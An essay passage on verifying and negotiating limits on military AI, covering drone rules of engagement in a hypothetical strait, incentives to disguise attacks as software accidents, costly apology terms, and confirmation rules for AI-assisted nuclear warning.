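Inspectors can count missiles, but counting the lines of code in a drone won't tell them how it will behave. Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, compare verifying limits on AI with verifying the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked alike from outside, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable test exists for AI. Research into the inner workings of neural networks hasn't produced evidence that experts would generally accept. Even if it had, a navy could load different software the day after an inspection.

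This objection is strong against limits on software but much weaker against rules about behaviour. The 1972 agreement involved no inspections, because a captain could see whether the other ship was pointing its guns at him. Southern radar can likewise show whether a northern drone stayed 500 metres away, but not whether it checked its target for ten seconds or one, so the most useful promise in the strait is also the hardest to verify. Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for arms control in AI and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness rather than agreed limits.

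A rule that treats accidents leniently also gives states a reason to lie. A state could deliberately sink a rival's patrol boat, blame a software fault, apologise, and still benefit from the sinking. Such false claims would make genuine ones harder to believe.

The north can respond by asking for something that a government lying about an accident would be less willing to do. Suppose the north thinks that accident and attack are equally likely. If apologising has no consequences, the south will apologise in either case, so an apology doesn't help the north judge which happened. But suppose the agreement also requires the south to ground all drones of that type for a month, hand over the recordings and pay for the boat. If 90 per cent of governments that had a real accident would comply, and only 20 per cent of those that attacked on purpose, there is about an 82 per cent chance that a south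 that complies is telling the truth. Grounding the drones also keeps the north safe from them for a month, whether it was an accident or an attack.

Recordings are a lot to ask for because they reveal how the weapon works. A neutral third country might examine them instead. Even after a real accident, the south might still refuse to protect its secrets, and the north would then have to decide with little information.

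### The price of waiting

Armed forces mostly object that caution loses battles. Russia told the CCW meeting that autonomous weapons have large benefits, including better compliance with humanitarian law, and the Pentagon's January strategy is based on the belief that the faster side wins. The armed forces may be right in a war with thousands of engagements a day.

In peacetime, a side can check longer before firing and lose surprisingly few drones. Suppose the drones in the strait fight five real duels a year. If the north checked for ten seconds and the south for one, the north would lose two more drones a year and avoid about one wrongful shot. A government that fears a crisis more than the loss of two drones might accept that even without an agreement. It has less reason to accept it once war seems close, because whoever switches to fast settings first gains an advantage. A rule that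 applies only in peacetime therefore needs to require notice, such as a day, before a side leaves it, but a government planning an attack would not give that notice.

Some restrictions could also make matters worse. A ban on AI in warning systems would take away the extra minutes leaders could get from earlier detection. This argues against sweeping bans, but the benefit depends on how the government uses the time. If it shortens its procedure and prepares to launch sooner, it gains nothing and makes a false alarm more dangerous. Nuclear states could keep the software but promise not to act on a warning until a second kind of sensor confirms it. American officers followed roughly that practice in 1979, and a government could adopt it alone, since waiting for confirmation also protects it from its own mistakes.
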